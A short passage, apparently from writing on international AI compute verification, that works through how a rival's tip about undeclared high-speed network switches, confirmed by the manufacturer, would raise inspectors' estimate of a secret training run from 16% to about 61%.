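A physical lead would help the rival most. Suppose the rival supplies the serial numbers of several hundred high-speed network switches that it says are in the hall. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. When the inspectors ask, the manufacturer confirms that it shipped those switches to the site, although the operator never declared them. If this is eight times as likely with a secret training run as without one, the probability of a secret run rises from 16% to about 61%. The inspectors could then request an inspection and show the council the manufacturer's records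 without knowing who the rival's source was.
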